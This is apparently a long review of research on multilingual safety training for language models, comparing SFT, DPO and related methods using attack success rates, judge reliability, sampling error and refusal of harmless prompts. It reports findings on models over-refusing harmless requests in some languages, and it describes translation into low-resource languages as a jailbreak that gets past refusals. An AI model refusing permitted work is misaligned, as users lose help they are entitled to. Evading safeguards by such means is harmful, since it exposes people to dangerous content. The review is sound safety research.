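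| Model | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The study's best-known figure, a rise of 16.6 points for Gemma 2, comes from the worst of five runs. The average rise was 14.7 points, which is still very large. Llama 3's small rise disappeared over repeated runs, while Qwen 3's persisted. Updating all of Gemma 2's parameters instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same result. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

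Lemofouet and colleagues write in their review that this distillation improved resistance to jailbreaks in both high- and low-resource languages, and treat the 16.6 points as a caveat. But in the main experiment, training on all the answers raised the unsafe rate for every model in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Only the filtered data brought an improvement, and only for two of the three models.

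Zhang and colleagues partly blame "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss the harmful subject at length. For example, o1-mini wrote a long, critical assessment when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas. A small model trained on such answers may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning where to stop. A language model classified 33% of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals.

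The remaining 10% fitted neither description and included answers that complied with a harmful request. Training only on simple refusals removed both these and the boundary answers, so either could have caused the damage. The filtered set was also much smaller, and Zhang and colleagues did not train on a random subset of the same size for comparison.

They consider the most important cause to be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model learned before. Their evidence is that Llama 3's accuracy in mathematics fell from 70% to 63%. But after training on simple refusals, its accuracy was just as low, at 61%, and its unsafe rate had halved. So a general loss of ability can't be the main reason the unfiltered answers made models less safe, though the models may still have forgotten some of their earlier refusals.

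That possibility would help explain why SFT worked so well for Üstün and colleagues. Their model had no safety training to lose and complied with nine in ten harmful prompts, so even imperfect refusals were a large improvement. Gemma 2 already gave unsafe replies to only 5% of prompts, and o1-mini's answers could easily be worse training data than what Gemma 2's developers had used.

Six of MultiJail's ten languages were absent from the distillation data, so the study also provides evidence about transfer. In Swahili and Javanese, Llama 3's unsafe rate fell by about 3 points, even with the unfiltered data. Before training, Qwen 3 gave irrelevant or incoherent replies to 87% of the Swahili prompts. After training, it gave fewer of these but more unsafe replies, which suggests that its ability to answer in Swahili had improved more than its ability to refuse.

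Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on preference pairs, so DPO might have done just as badly with o1-mini's answers. They also did not report how often their models refused harmless requests, which matters most for the models trained only on simple refusals.

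## Does a lower harm score mean that the model refuses?

A model can get a low harm score by refusing harmful prompts or by failing to understand them. The difference hardly matters for a good chatbot in English, because its replies are nearly always relevant. In low-resource languages, most replies can be irrelevant, and how a study counts them can determine which training method looks better.

### Harmful replies per 100 prompts

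For every language, Shen and colleagues report a following rate, the share of prompts that get a relevant reply, and a harmful rate, the share of those replies that are harmful. Multiplying the two gives the number of harmful replies per 100 prompts, and the other relevant replies are refusals. In Hausa, for example, Llama-2-chat gave a relevant reply to 40 prompts in 100, and 49% of those replies were harmful, so there were 19.6 harmful replies and 20.4 refusals.

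This calculation was done for each language, and the table shows the average for each group. All figures are per 100 prompts, and the replies not shown were irrelevant.

| Model | English: harmful | English: refused | Other four high-resource: harmful | Other four high-resource: refused | Five low-resource: harmful | Five low-resource: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 2 | 22.4 | 3.6 | 26.0 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
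| SFT in English | 19.4 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 4.9 |
| RLHF in English | 23.4 | 15.6 | 31.6 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 5.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 17.2 | 15.8 | 23.0 | 16.0 | 19.9 | 8.3 |
| Multilingual RLHF | 18.3 | 10.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 18.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama-2-chat | 26.7 | 62.3 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 20.9 | 15.9 |

In the low-resource languages, 57.0% of Llama-2-chat's relevant replies are harmful, much lower than the untuned model's 80.4%. Yet Llama-2-chat gives one more harmful reply per 100 prompts. It gives irrelevant replies to 63 prompts in 100, compared with 75 for the untuned model, and nearly all of the net increase in relevant replies is refusals. Extra refusals lower the harmful percentage even if the number of harmful replies stays the same.

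The same effect appears in English. RLHF on English data lowered the harmful rate, but the number of harmful replies per 100 prompts rose from 22.4 to 23.4. SFT halved the harmful rate but lowered the number of harmful replies only to 19.4.

The number of harmful replies per 100 prompts is the right measure of how much harmful text a model would produce. The harmful rate is better for studying how a model responds to requests it has understood, although training also changes which requests it understands. The number of refusals per 100 prompts, read alongside the number of irrelevant replies, is the most direct measure of how much refusal carries over from English.

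By that count, English RLHF carried over to the other four high-resource languages better than English SFT did. RLHF raised refusals there from 8.7 to 13.4 per 100, while SFT raised them only to 9.8. But RLHF also raised harmful replies from 26.0 to 31.6. It seems to have made Llama 2 give relevant replies more often in these languages, both by helping and by refusing, so the added refusals are poor evidence that it made the model safer. In the low-resource languages, neither method changed either count by as much as one reply per 100, so the finding that refusal did not spread there holds however the replies are counted.

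### What studies do with irrelevant replies

In the low-resource languages, whether multilingual SFT or multilingual RLHF does better depends on what counts as a successful attack. If only harmful replies count, the attack success rate is slightly lower after RLHF (18.5%) than after SFT (19.9%). If everything except a refusal counts, SFT has the lower rate, 91.7% compared with 94.9% for RLHF. Hausa is the extreme case. After multilingual RLHF, the model gave a relevant reply to only 10 Hausa prompts in 100, about 8 of them harmful replies and about 2 refusals. Because so few replies were relevant, it produced fewer harmful ones than any other version of Llama 2 did in any of the ten languages.

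Zhao and colleagues use the second rule. According to their evaluation appendix, GPT-4o translates each reply into English and then labels it a meaningful refusal, unsafe or irrelevant. They attribute this procedure to Deng and colleagues, who counted only unsafe replies as successful attacks, so the two papers' attack success rates on MultiJail are not comparable. In a preliminary test by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 98% in Swahili, but they note that it often writes unrelated text in Swahili and Bengali. The 98% therefore shows that the model almost never refused, but not how often it helped. The rule is defensible because a garbled reply is not a refusal, but it allows a method to improve its score just by making the model more fluent in Swahili.

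How far apart two rules can be is clearest in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated 50 AdvBench requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, sent them to three open models, and counted the best result in any of the four languages. Keyword matching, which looks only for the absence of typical refusal phrases, put the attack success rate at 96.0%. A classifier trained on human preferences put it at 62.7%. The third evaluator was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a test of how useful a harmful reply would be:

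score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply scored above 0.5, so a reply rated 3 on both scales doesn't count. By this standard the attack succeeded 2.7% of the time.

Translation ranked first among eight attacks by keyword matching (96.0%) and last by the StrongREJECT rules (2.7%). These scores suggest that the models rarely refused a request in all four languages and rarely gave useful help in any of them. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 selected replies from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The 2.7% may be too low, because nobody compared the verdicts of the evaluator that applied those rules with human labels.

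*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* avoids the problem by counting unrelated replies as a separate group. On single translated prompts, language was significantly associated with the type of reply (p < 0.001), but not with harm alone. Language evidently affected how often these commercial models gave unrelated replies.

An audit in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) also classifies the harmless replies. Ten models received harmful requests in seven languages and could call a tool. When they did not call it, only 2.0% of their 6,868 replies were harmful. But for Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, only 22% of the replies without a tool call in Lao and 20% in Haitian Creole were refusals. Most of the others misunderstood the request or deflected because of the language. These percentages may rest on very few replies, since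 the model nearly always called the tool. For the larger Qwen-3.5-27B, every reply without a tool call was a refusal. But greater size alone doesn't guarantee refusal, since Gemma-4-31B answered up to 24.5% of harmful requests directly, most often in Igbo.

### How reliable automatic judges are outside English

Few researchers can pay native speakers to read thousands of replies, so a language model, called a judge, usually classifies them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that use such judges. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Four of the 33 papers dealt with safety or toxicity, and in three of those, researchers did not check the judge at all.

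The survey also cites Fu and Liu, who found that judges were inconsistent across 25 languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.3. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. Hada and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. These findings mostly concern the general quality of text, so they may not fully apply to refusals, which are easier to recognise.

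The results of checks on safety labels look better. For *IndicSafe* (2026), eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 replies, and GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi when the only labels were safe and unsafe. But neither study shows how well a judge would do in Igbo or Kamba.

Judge errors distort some comparisons more than others. Let p be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then

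measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If s and f are the same for two training methods tested in one language, the judge multiplies the gap between them by s − f but keeps their order. Comparing languages is riskier because s and f can differ between them. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies in English but 60% in Igbo, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both. True harmful rates of 20% in English and 30% in Igbo would then be measured as 22% and 21.5%. Comparisons of methods can also be wrong if the judge is more lenient towards one method's style of reply, as GPT-4 was towards the SFT model in the Aya experiment.

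Shen and colleagues translate replies into English before judging them, as do Zhao and colleagues. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares judging translated replies with judging the originals, using replies about restricting human rights. The two methods agreed well in high- and medium-resource languages. However, judging in English made replies seem somewhat more favourable to restrictions on average, and gave more scores at the extremes. If translation affects judgements of harm in the same way, it would slightly exaggerate harm.

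Translating replies before judging them can also hide harm, because the translator may refuse. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, had several models translate 70 test items into Thai. With the instructions they later adopted, GPT-4o produced five unusable outputs, some of which looked like refusals. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate the replies they judged. If it declined to translate a harmful reply, the judge could mistake that refusal for the tested model's, and the most harmful replies would be the most likely to go uncounted. Al Sahili and colleagues avoided this in their tests by giving the judge each reply in its original language.

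### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also lower every harm score by refusing too much. Al Sahili and colleagues tested for this in English and 11 other languages with XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look unsafe. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen2.5-7B in five of these languages.

| Language | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Difference (points) |
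|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5 | 6.4 | 75.1 |
| Chinese | 80.8 | 13.0 | 67.8 |
| Hindi | 83.9 | 19.8 | 64.1 |
| Turkish | 75.1 | 20.6 | 54.5 |
| Persian | 76.6 | 22.9 | 53.7 |

Qwen2.5 refused three times as many harmless prompts in Hindi as in English, although it seemed equally safe in both languages on unsafe prompts alone. It seemed even safer in Bengali. Its average harm score under the StrongREJECT rules, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 1.4 in Bengali and 6.5 in English, and it refused 60% of a set of disguised harmful prompts in Bengali, compared with 19% in English. But it also refused 23.7% of the harmless prompts in Bengali, its highest rate in any language. It seems more likely that the model declines when it is unsure than that it recognises harm better in Bengali.

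Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite, refusing 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts did not differ significantly from English in any language. Since both models received the same translations, poor translation alone can't explain why Qwen2.5 refused so many harmless prompts. Some prompts may still have lost their innocent meaning in translation, because XSTest relies on fine distinctions. An automatic check gave a prompt and its translation the same label, harmful or harmless, only 90% of the time.

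None of the 11 languages is as low-resource as Hausa or Igbo. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a finding that refusals of harmless prompts do not differ clearly between English and African languages, so the pattern in Qwen2.5 may not be general. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) has a much larger test, with 8,400 harmless but toxic-seeming prompts in seven languages. Testing with harmless prompts is also important for comparing training methods. In the Hausa experiment, the model refused harmless prompts much less often after DPO than after SFT alone, and a test with only harmful prompts would not have shown this difference.

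### How large a gap chance can produce

Even with a perfect judge, a rate measured on a limited number of prompts is uncertain. If a model gives harmful replies to a share p of all prompts of a certain kind, and a study samples n of them, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The table gives this margin in percentage points for 100 prompts, the 315 in MultiJail, and the 1,400 per language in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*.

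| True rate | 100 prompts | 315 prompts | 1,400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5.9 | ±3.3 | ±1.6 |
| 20% | ±7.8 | ±4.4 | ±2.1 |
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±5.5 | ±2.6 |

The margin for the difference between two independently measured rates is √2 times as large. When the rates are around 20%, two models must differ by about 11 points on 100 prompts, or 6 points on 315, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. In the preliminary test by Zhao and colleagues, which used 100 prompts, Llama 3.1 had attack success rates of 55% in Bengali and 57% in Swahili, a gap too small to be evidence of a difference.

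Even if a study finds no harmful replies to 100 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or about 1% with 315 prompts. Gemma 2 had an attack success rate of 0% on the 100 English prompts and 2.5% on MultiJail in English, which is compatible with the same underlying rate. The harmful rate is the least certain measure when few replies are relevant. With only 10 relevant Hausa replies per 100 prompts after multilingual RLHF, its standard error would be about 13 percentage points.

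Studies usually send the same prompts to every model, which makes the difference between two models' rates less uncertain, because only the prompts on which they behave differently add to the uncertainty. If two models both have a rate of 20% on 315 prompts but behave differently on only 10% of them, the margin of error for their difference falls from about 6 points to 3.5. Al Sahili and colleagues account for this with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the shared prompts and recalculates the difference each time. Most papers on training report only the rates, and readers can't calculate the smaller margin from those.

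These margins also leave out variation between training runs and between replies to the same prompt. A model that refuses a request once may still answer it on a later try. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-chat 50 harmful requests in plain English, and it refused all of them on a single try. When they sampled 100 replies to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, the StrongREJECT evaluator rated at least one reply harmful for half of the requests. The true share is probably lower, because some of the replies were incoherent and picking the worst of 100 also picks out the evaluator's mistakes.

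## Which method does better on the same translated data?

Neither SFT nor DPO does better overall when researchers train copies of the same model on the same multilingual requests, one with each method. Two studies allow 119 direct comparisons, each covering one model, one language and one set of test prompts. SFT had the lower attack success rate in 59 and DPO in 58, with two ties. Which method does better depends heavily on the model, and attack success rates don't measure some serious side effects.

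The Aya experiment found SFT on preferred answers about as safe as SFT followed by DPO, but only in six well-resourced languages. The two newer studies add Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Both start from finished chat models that already refuse most harmful requests in English, so they measure what another round of SFT or DPO adds.

### Seven hundred pairs in seven languages

Zhao and colleagues took 100 harmful English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety preference pairs. For each prompt, the preferred answer was a refusal written by the model to be trained, and the rejected answer was a harmful one from the dataset. They translated the prompts and both answers with Google Translate into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. SFT used only the 700 refusals, while DPO and related methods also used the 700 harmful answers.

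Zhao and colleagues tried plain DPO, seven variants of it, and MPO, the new method they propose. Among the variants, KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and rDPO allows for mislabelled pairs. IPO, R-DPO and SimPO change how the loss measures or limits the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. CPO and ORPO add the SFT loss on the preferred answer to a preference loss. The table gives the average attack success rate on MultiJail, in percent, across six of the seven training languages, counting irrelevant replies as successes.

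| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9 | 11.0 | 37.6 |
| SFT | 22.3 | 10.1 | 35.2 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 10.6 | 36.0 |
| IPO | 19.1 | 11.1 | 35.7 |
| KTO | 18.6 | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 8.8 | 36.2 |
| SimPO | 23.0 | 11.3 | 36.5 |
| R-DPO | 26.5 | 12.1 | 33.2 |
| rDPO | 33.3 | 11.3 | 36.2 |
| CPO | 44.2 | 9.3 | 34.1 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 6.8 | 30.3 |

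DPO clearly beat SFT on Llama 3.1. Its rate was lower in all six languages, by an average of 7.6 points, or 144 of 1,890 replies. SFT was ahead by 10 replies on Gemma 2 and by 15 on Qwen2.5, which are practically ties.

Results also varied widely among the preference methods. On Llama 3.1, four of the eight existing preference methods did worse than SFT, and CPO and rDPO left the model less safe than before training. On Gemma 2, the only existing preference methods that beat SFT were ORPO and CPO, the two that include the SFT loss. rDPO did poorly even though it was designed for noisy data. It assumes that some pairs have the better and worse answers swapped, whereas a bad translation garbles both answers and usually leaves their order intact.

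SFT and DPO barely changed Llama 3.1's attack success rate on MultiJail in Swahili, even though both used Swahili refusals. The rate was 37.8% before training, 39.4% after SFT and 37.1% after DPO. But the model knew enough Swahili to refuse much more often, since ORPO lowered the rate to 21.3% and MPO to 10.8%. On the Swahili version of AdvBench, the rate fell from 48.6% to 17.3% with SFT and 18.2% with DPO. The results for Qwen2.5 better support the view that pretraining sets the limit. Qwen2.5's Swahili rate stayed at 98% or 99% with every existing method and fell only to 92% with MPO, and the model often answers Swahili prompts with unrelated text.

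The choice of learning rates may have favoured DPO. Zhao and colleagues searched between 3×10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for all the existing methods, including SFT. These rates are common for DPO but low for SFT, so SFT may have been undertrained. In the Aya experiment, by contrast, too low a rate may have weakened DPO's results.

### The reward gap

MPO comes from an observation about how strongly a model prefers safe answers in each language. Zhao and colleagues measure this with the reward gap:

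reward gap = log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is the average log probability per token. Without the division by |y|, a long harmful answer would look improbable just because it has more tokens than a short refusal. The table gives the average gap on 100 translated prompt–answer pairs and the attack success rate on the same prompts.

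| Language | Llama 3.1: gap | Attack success (%) | Gemma 2: gap | Attack success (%) | Qwen2.5: gap | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9 | 2.32 | 0 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 | 0.69 | 9 | 1.81 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 | 0.44 | 14 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 | 0.42 | 24 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 | 0.41 | 26 | 0.20 | 98 |

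For Llama 3.1 in English, a gap of 1.58 means that the tokens of the safe answer are typically about 4.9 (e^1.58) times as probable as those of the harmful one. In Swahili, where the gap is 0.05, they are only 1.05 times as probable. Within each model, languages with a larger gap have a lower attack success rate, with a few small exceptions.

The link depends on how the gap is measured. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the gap as DPO defines it, relative to the base model and without dividing by length. By that measure, Llama 3.1 had a larger gap in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0), although it was far less safe in Bengali. Dividing by length may also distort the comparison, because models often split Bengali words into many small pieces, and the later pieces are easy to predict whether the answer is safe or harmful. This would shrink the gap in Bengali even if the model preferred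 the safe answer as strongly as in English.

MPO trains the gap in each other language to match the gap in English:

MPO loss = (β · gap in the other language − gap in English)² + penalty for changing the model's internal vectors for English prompts

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model and is computed separately for each pair. For a Swahili pair with Llama 3.1's average gaps, 0.05 in Swahili and 1.58 in English, and its β of 1, the first term before training is (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. If training raises the Swahili gap to 1.00, the term falls to 0.34, and at 1.58 it reaches zero. Above 1.58 the term rises again, so training would lower a gap of 2.00. DPO sets no such target, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows.

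Zhao and colleagues describe this as transferring safety from English, but their tests suggest that much of the gain comes from aiming at a large gap. When they replaced each pair's English gap with the constant 1.58, Llama 3.1's attack success rate on MultiJail was 5.1%, slightly lower than the 6.0% with the real English gaps. Quality in ordinary conversation was also slightly lower with the constant, at 5.17 out of 10 compared with 5.25. They write that the constant gave only limited gains, which seems inconsistent with these results.

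The same pattern appears when the target comes from other languages. The attack success rate rose to 58.2% when the target was the Bengali gaps, which average only 0.04, and to 56.9% when it was a constant 0.1. Qwen2.5 is an exception, because something besides the size of the target mattered. Its average gaps in Chinese and English are nearly equal, but aiming at the Chinese gaps gave a rate of 30.3% and aiming at the English ones gave 35.6%.

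### Four training languages, ten test languages

Zhao and colleagues tested only languages that were in their training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* comes closer to testing transfer, because it trained models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and also tested them in six other languages: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese.

The training prompts came from XSafety, a professionally translated set. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a safe and an unsafe answer in the same language, so the answers were not translations. SFT again used only the safe answers. The tests were MultiJail and 500 translated prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Incoherent or irrelevant replies again counted as successful attacks.

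The table gives average attack success rates on MultiJail, in percent, calculated from the study's results for each language.

| Model | Training languages: before | SFT | DPO | Other languages: before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 14.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 24.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 chat (7B) | 23.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 35.2 | 18.7 |
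| Llama 3 (8B) | 9.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 28.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 |

In the languages absent from training, DPO did better on Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, and SFT did slightly better on Qwen 3 and Llama 3. The same method led on each model with the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, though SFT's lead on Llama 3 was larger. Preference training does not seem to carry over better in general, since DPO led on only two of the four models.

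Results in a single language can differ sharply from these averages. On Qwen 3, SFT had a lower average attack success rate than DPO across the ten languages (17.1% against 19.5%), but it nearly doubled the rate in Javanese, from 19.7% to 35.9%. DPO raised the Javanese rate only to 23.2%. SFT doesn't generally fail in Javanese, though. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it lowered Qwen 3's Javanese rate from 18.0% to 16.6%, and DPO lowered it to 17.0%. On Llama 3, SFT cut the Javanese rate on MultiJail from 39.4% to 6.4%.

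The Llama 2 result is more consistent. With SFT, the attack success rate rose from 51% to 96% in Thai and from 32% to 95% in Swahili, and the results were similar on the second set of prompts. Without these two languages, SFT would have beaten DPO on MultiJail by 8.7% to 14.0%. After SFT, the model hardly ever refused in Thai or Swahili, but it is unclear how much harmful help it gave, since the rates include incoherent replies.

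### An independent check on MPO

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* retrained all the methods, including SFT, DPO and MPO, on its own data rather than copying figures from Zhao and colleagues. Even for the untrained Qwen2.5, one paper reports an attack success rate of 73% in Bengali and the other 35%, although both used the same MultiJail prompts, had GPT-4o judge the replies and counted irrelevant replies as successful attacks. The two studies must have generated or judged the replies differently, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

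The ranking of preference methods did not replicate either. Zhao and colleagues found that rDPO was among the worst methods on Llama 3.1 and that ORPO was the best of the existing ones. In the later study, rDPO had the lowest MultiJail rate of any preference method on Llama 3, at 6.1%, while ORPO's rate was 11.1%. MPO (11.8%) did worse on that model than both SFT (8.5%) and DPO (8.4%), but it did best of the older methods on Qwen 3. The retrained MPO may have been at a disadvantage because it used refusals written by GPT-4o, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the model's own refusals. Still, MPO's large lead in the original paper appears to depend on the model and the data.

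### Learning from the same model in English

The later study's own method, multilingual self-distillation, uses neither example answers nor preference pairs. It runs two copies of a model. The teacher receives a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali, together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English but answer in Bengali. The student receives only the Bengali prompt. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities for each next token match those of the teacher:

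distillation loss = average over tokens of wₜ · KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The weight wₜ is large where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability. This tends to happen at the words that determine whether the answer refuses or helps. In the on-policy version, the student generates the answers used for training, and in the off-policy version, the teacher does.

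On Llama 3, the on-policy version reduced the average MultiJail rate from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was absent from the training data, the rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, while SFT and DPO both left it above 50%. Llama 3's Swahili was therefore good enough for reliable refusal, so pretraining can't explain why SFT and DPO did worse. On Qwen 3, the off-policy version still had a Swahili rate of 63.8%, but this consisted of only 6.7% unsafe replies and 57.1% invalid ones, so the model's poor Swahili does seem to be the limiting factor there.

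The extra English context accounts for most of the improvement. Without the token weights, the rate on Llama 3 was still only 3.3%. When the teacher got a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and instruction, the rate was 11.6%, and the model's score on a knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. Üstün and colleagues' context distillation similarly gave a safety preamble only to the teacher. Both methods train the model to reproduce safe behaviour that it already shows when given extra context. On Llama 3, training this way made far more difference than the choice between SFT and DPO.

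### Counting wins by model and language

The next table shows how often SFT and DPO each had the lower attack success rate for each model. Each language counts once per set of test prompts. Zhao and colleagues tested six languages on MultiJail and seven on AdvBench, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* tested ten on each of its two sets.

| Source | Model | SFT lower | DPO lower | Tied |
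|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | Qwen2.5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | Qwen 3 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | Llama 2 chat | 13 | 7 | 0 |
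| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | Llama 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | | 59 | 58 | 2 |

On a given model, the method that does better in one language tends to do better in most languages. With Qwen2.5, which both studies tested, SFT did slightly better in one study, while DPO did better in three quarters of the comparisons in the other. Which method does better therefore depends on the data and training settings as well as the model.

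In the low-resource languages, SFT won 20 comparisons and DPO won 15, with one tie. Most of SFT's lead comes from Bengali, where SFT won 10 of 14 comparisons. Both studies included Bengali in their training data. In Swahili, DPO won 8 of 14.

This kind of count gives a difference of one reply the same weight as the 45-point gap between SFT and DPO in Thai on Llama 2. It also overstates the evidence, since all the results for a model come from the same trained copies. The averages seem slightly better for DPO. Its largest leads were over 7 points, on Llama 3.1 and Llama 2, while SFT's largest was 3.4 points, on Llama 3. DPO also lowered the average rate for every model and test set in the table, whereas SFT raised it on Llama 2. DPO therefore looks steadier, though the evidence for this comes from only one model.

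The later study also checked whether the judge or the training time affected its results. When GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rated the same replies to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, their ratings matched GPT-4o's on whether SFT or DPO was safer, for both Qwen 3 and Llama 3, but reversed the order of SFT and rDPO on Llama 3. Training time mattered more. DPO takes 29% to 38% longer than SFT to go through the same data, and when each method had only 30 minutes of training, SFT's lead over DPO on Llama 3 disappeared (9.2% for both).

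### Do bad translations hurt DPO more?

Zhao and colleagues argue that preference methods are highly sensitive to noisy data, so poor translations make them less effective. In one test, they had Llama 3.1 translate its own preference pairs instead of using Google Translate. After DPO with an added SFT loss on these translations, the MultiJail rate was 80% in Bengali and 81% in Swahili, compared with 23% and 37% for plain DPO on the Google translations. Translation quality probably explains much of the difference, although only the first run used the SFT loss.

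MPO reached 9% in Bengali and 11% in Swahili with the same self-translated pairs, so even poor pairs contain a usable signal. But the test didn't include SFT on these pairs, so it can't show that bad text harms DPO more than SFT.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* made a more direct comparison by having Qwen3-32B write the training answers instead of GPT-4o. On Qwen 3, these worse answers raised the attack success rate by about 2.4 points for both SFT and DPO, and by 4 points for MPO.

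Adding translated data doesn't always help DPO either. In the study of 12 European languages, the smaller Llama 3.1 model was safer in the low-resource languages after DPO on English alone than after DPO on all 12 languages, though the larger model was not. The study had no SFT arm, so it can't count toward either method.

### What SFT did to other abilities

A low attack success rate has little value if training has badly damaged the model's other abilities. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, SFT lowered Llama 3's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7% and its mathematics score from 56.0% to 20.8%. DPO did much less damage, leaving the model with 41.5% in knowledge and 53.1% in mathematics. The knowledge questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and SFT's lower score means that the model often gave no usable answer. If the SFT model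 had started to refuse ordinary questions or garble its answers, its low attack success rate would partly reflect that.

The other three models also lost more knowledge with SFT than with DPO, although Qwen 3 improved at mathematics after SFT (from 64.9% to 73.4%). The study adjusted all the parameters and tried learning rates up to 2×10⁻⁵, 20 times the highest rate Zhao and colleagues tried. These choices could explain why SFT produced such large gains and losses.

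The damage also occurred at lower learning rates. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2's score on Bengali mathematics problems fell from 66% to 44% after SFT but rose to 68% after DPO. It also fell to 46% after CPO and 50% after ORPO, the two preference methods that include the SFT loss. That loss trains the model to reproduce translated refusals token by token, which may have taught Gemma 2 bad Bengali. But Llama 3.1's score on Swahili mathematics problems rose from 41% to 54% after SFT.

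### Harmless prompts in the Singlish experiment

The two multilingual studies do not show how each method affects refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) measured this in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages, which previously had no explicit safety training. Their prompts came from Singaporean internet forums, so the Singlish was authentic, not machine-translated. For unsafe prompts, GPT-4o wrote refusals as the good answers, and SEA-Lion's original replies were the bad answers.

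The table gives results for 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 harmless test prompts, in percent.

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 0.2 | 50.5 |
| SFT | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| KTO | 76.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 92.7 | 69.4 | 7.4 |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4 | 24.0 | 8.1 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3 | 30.6 | 8.4 |

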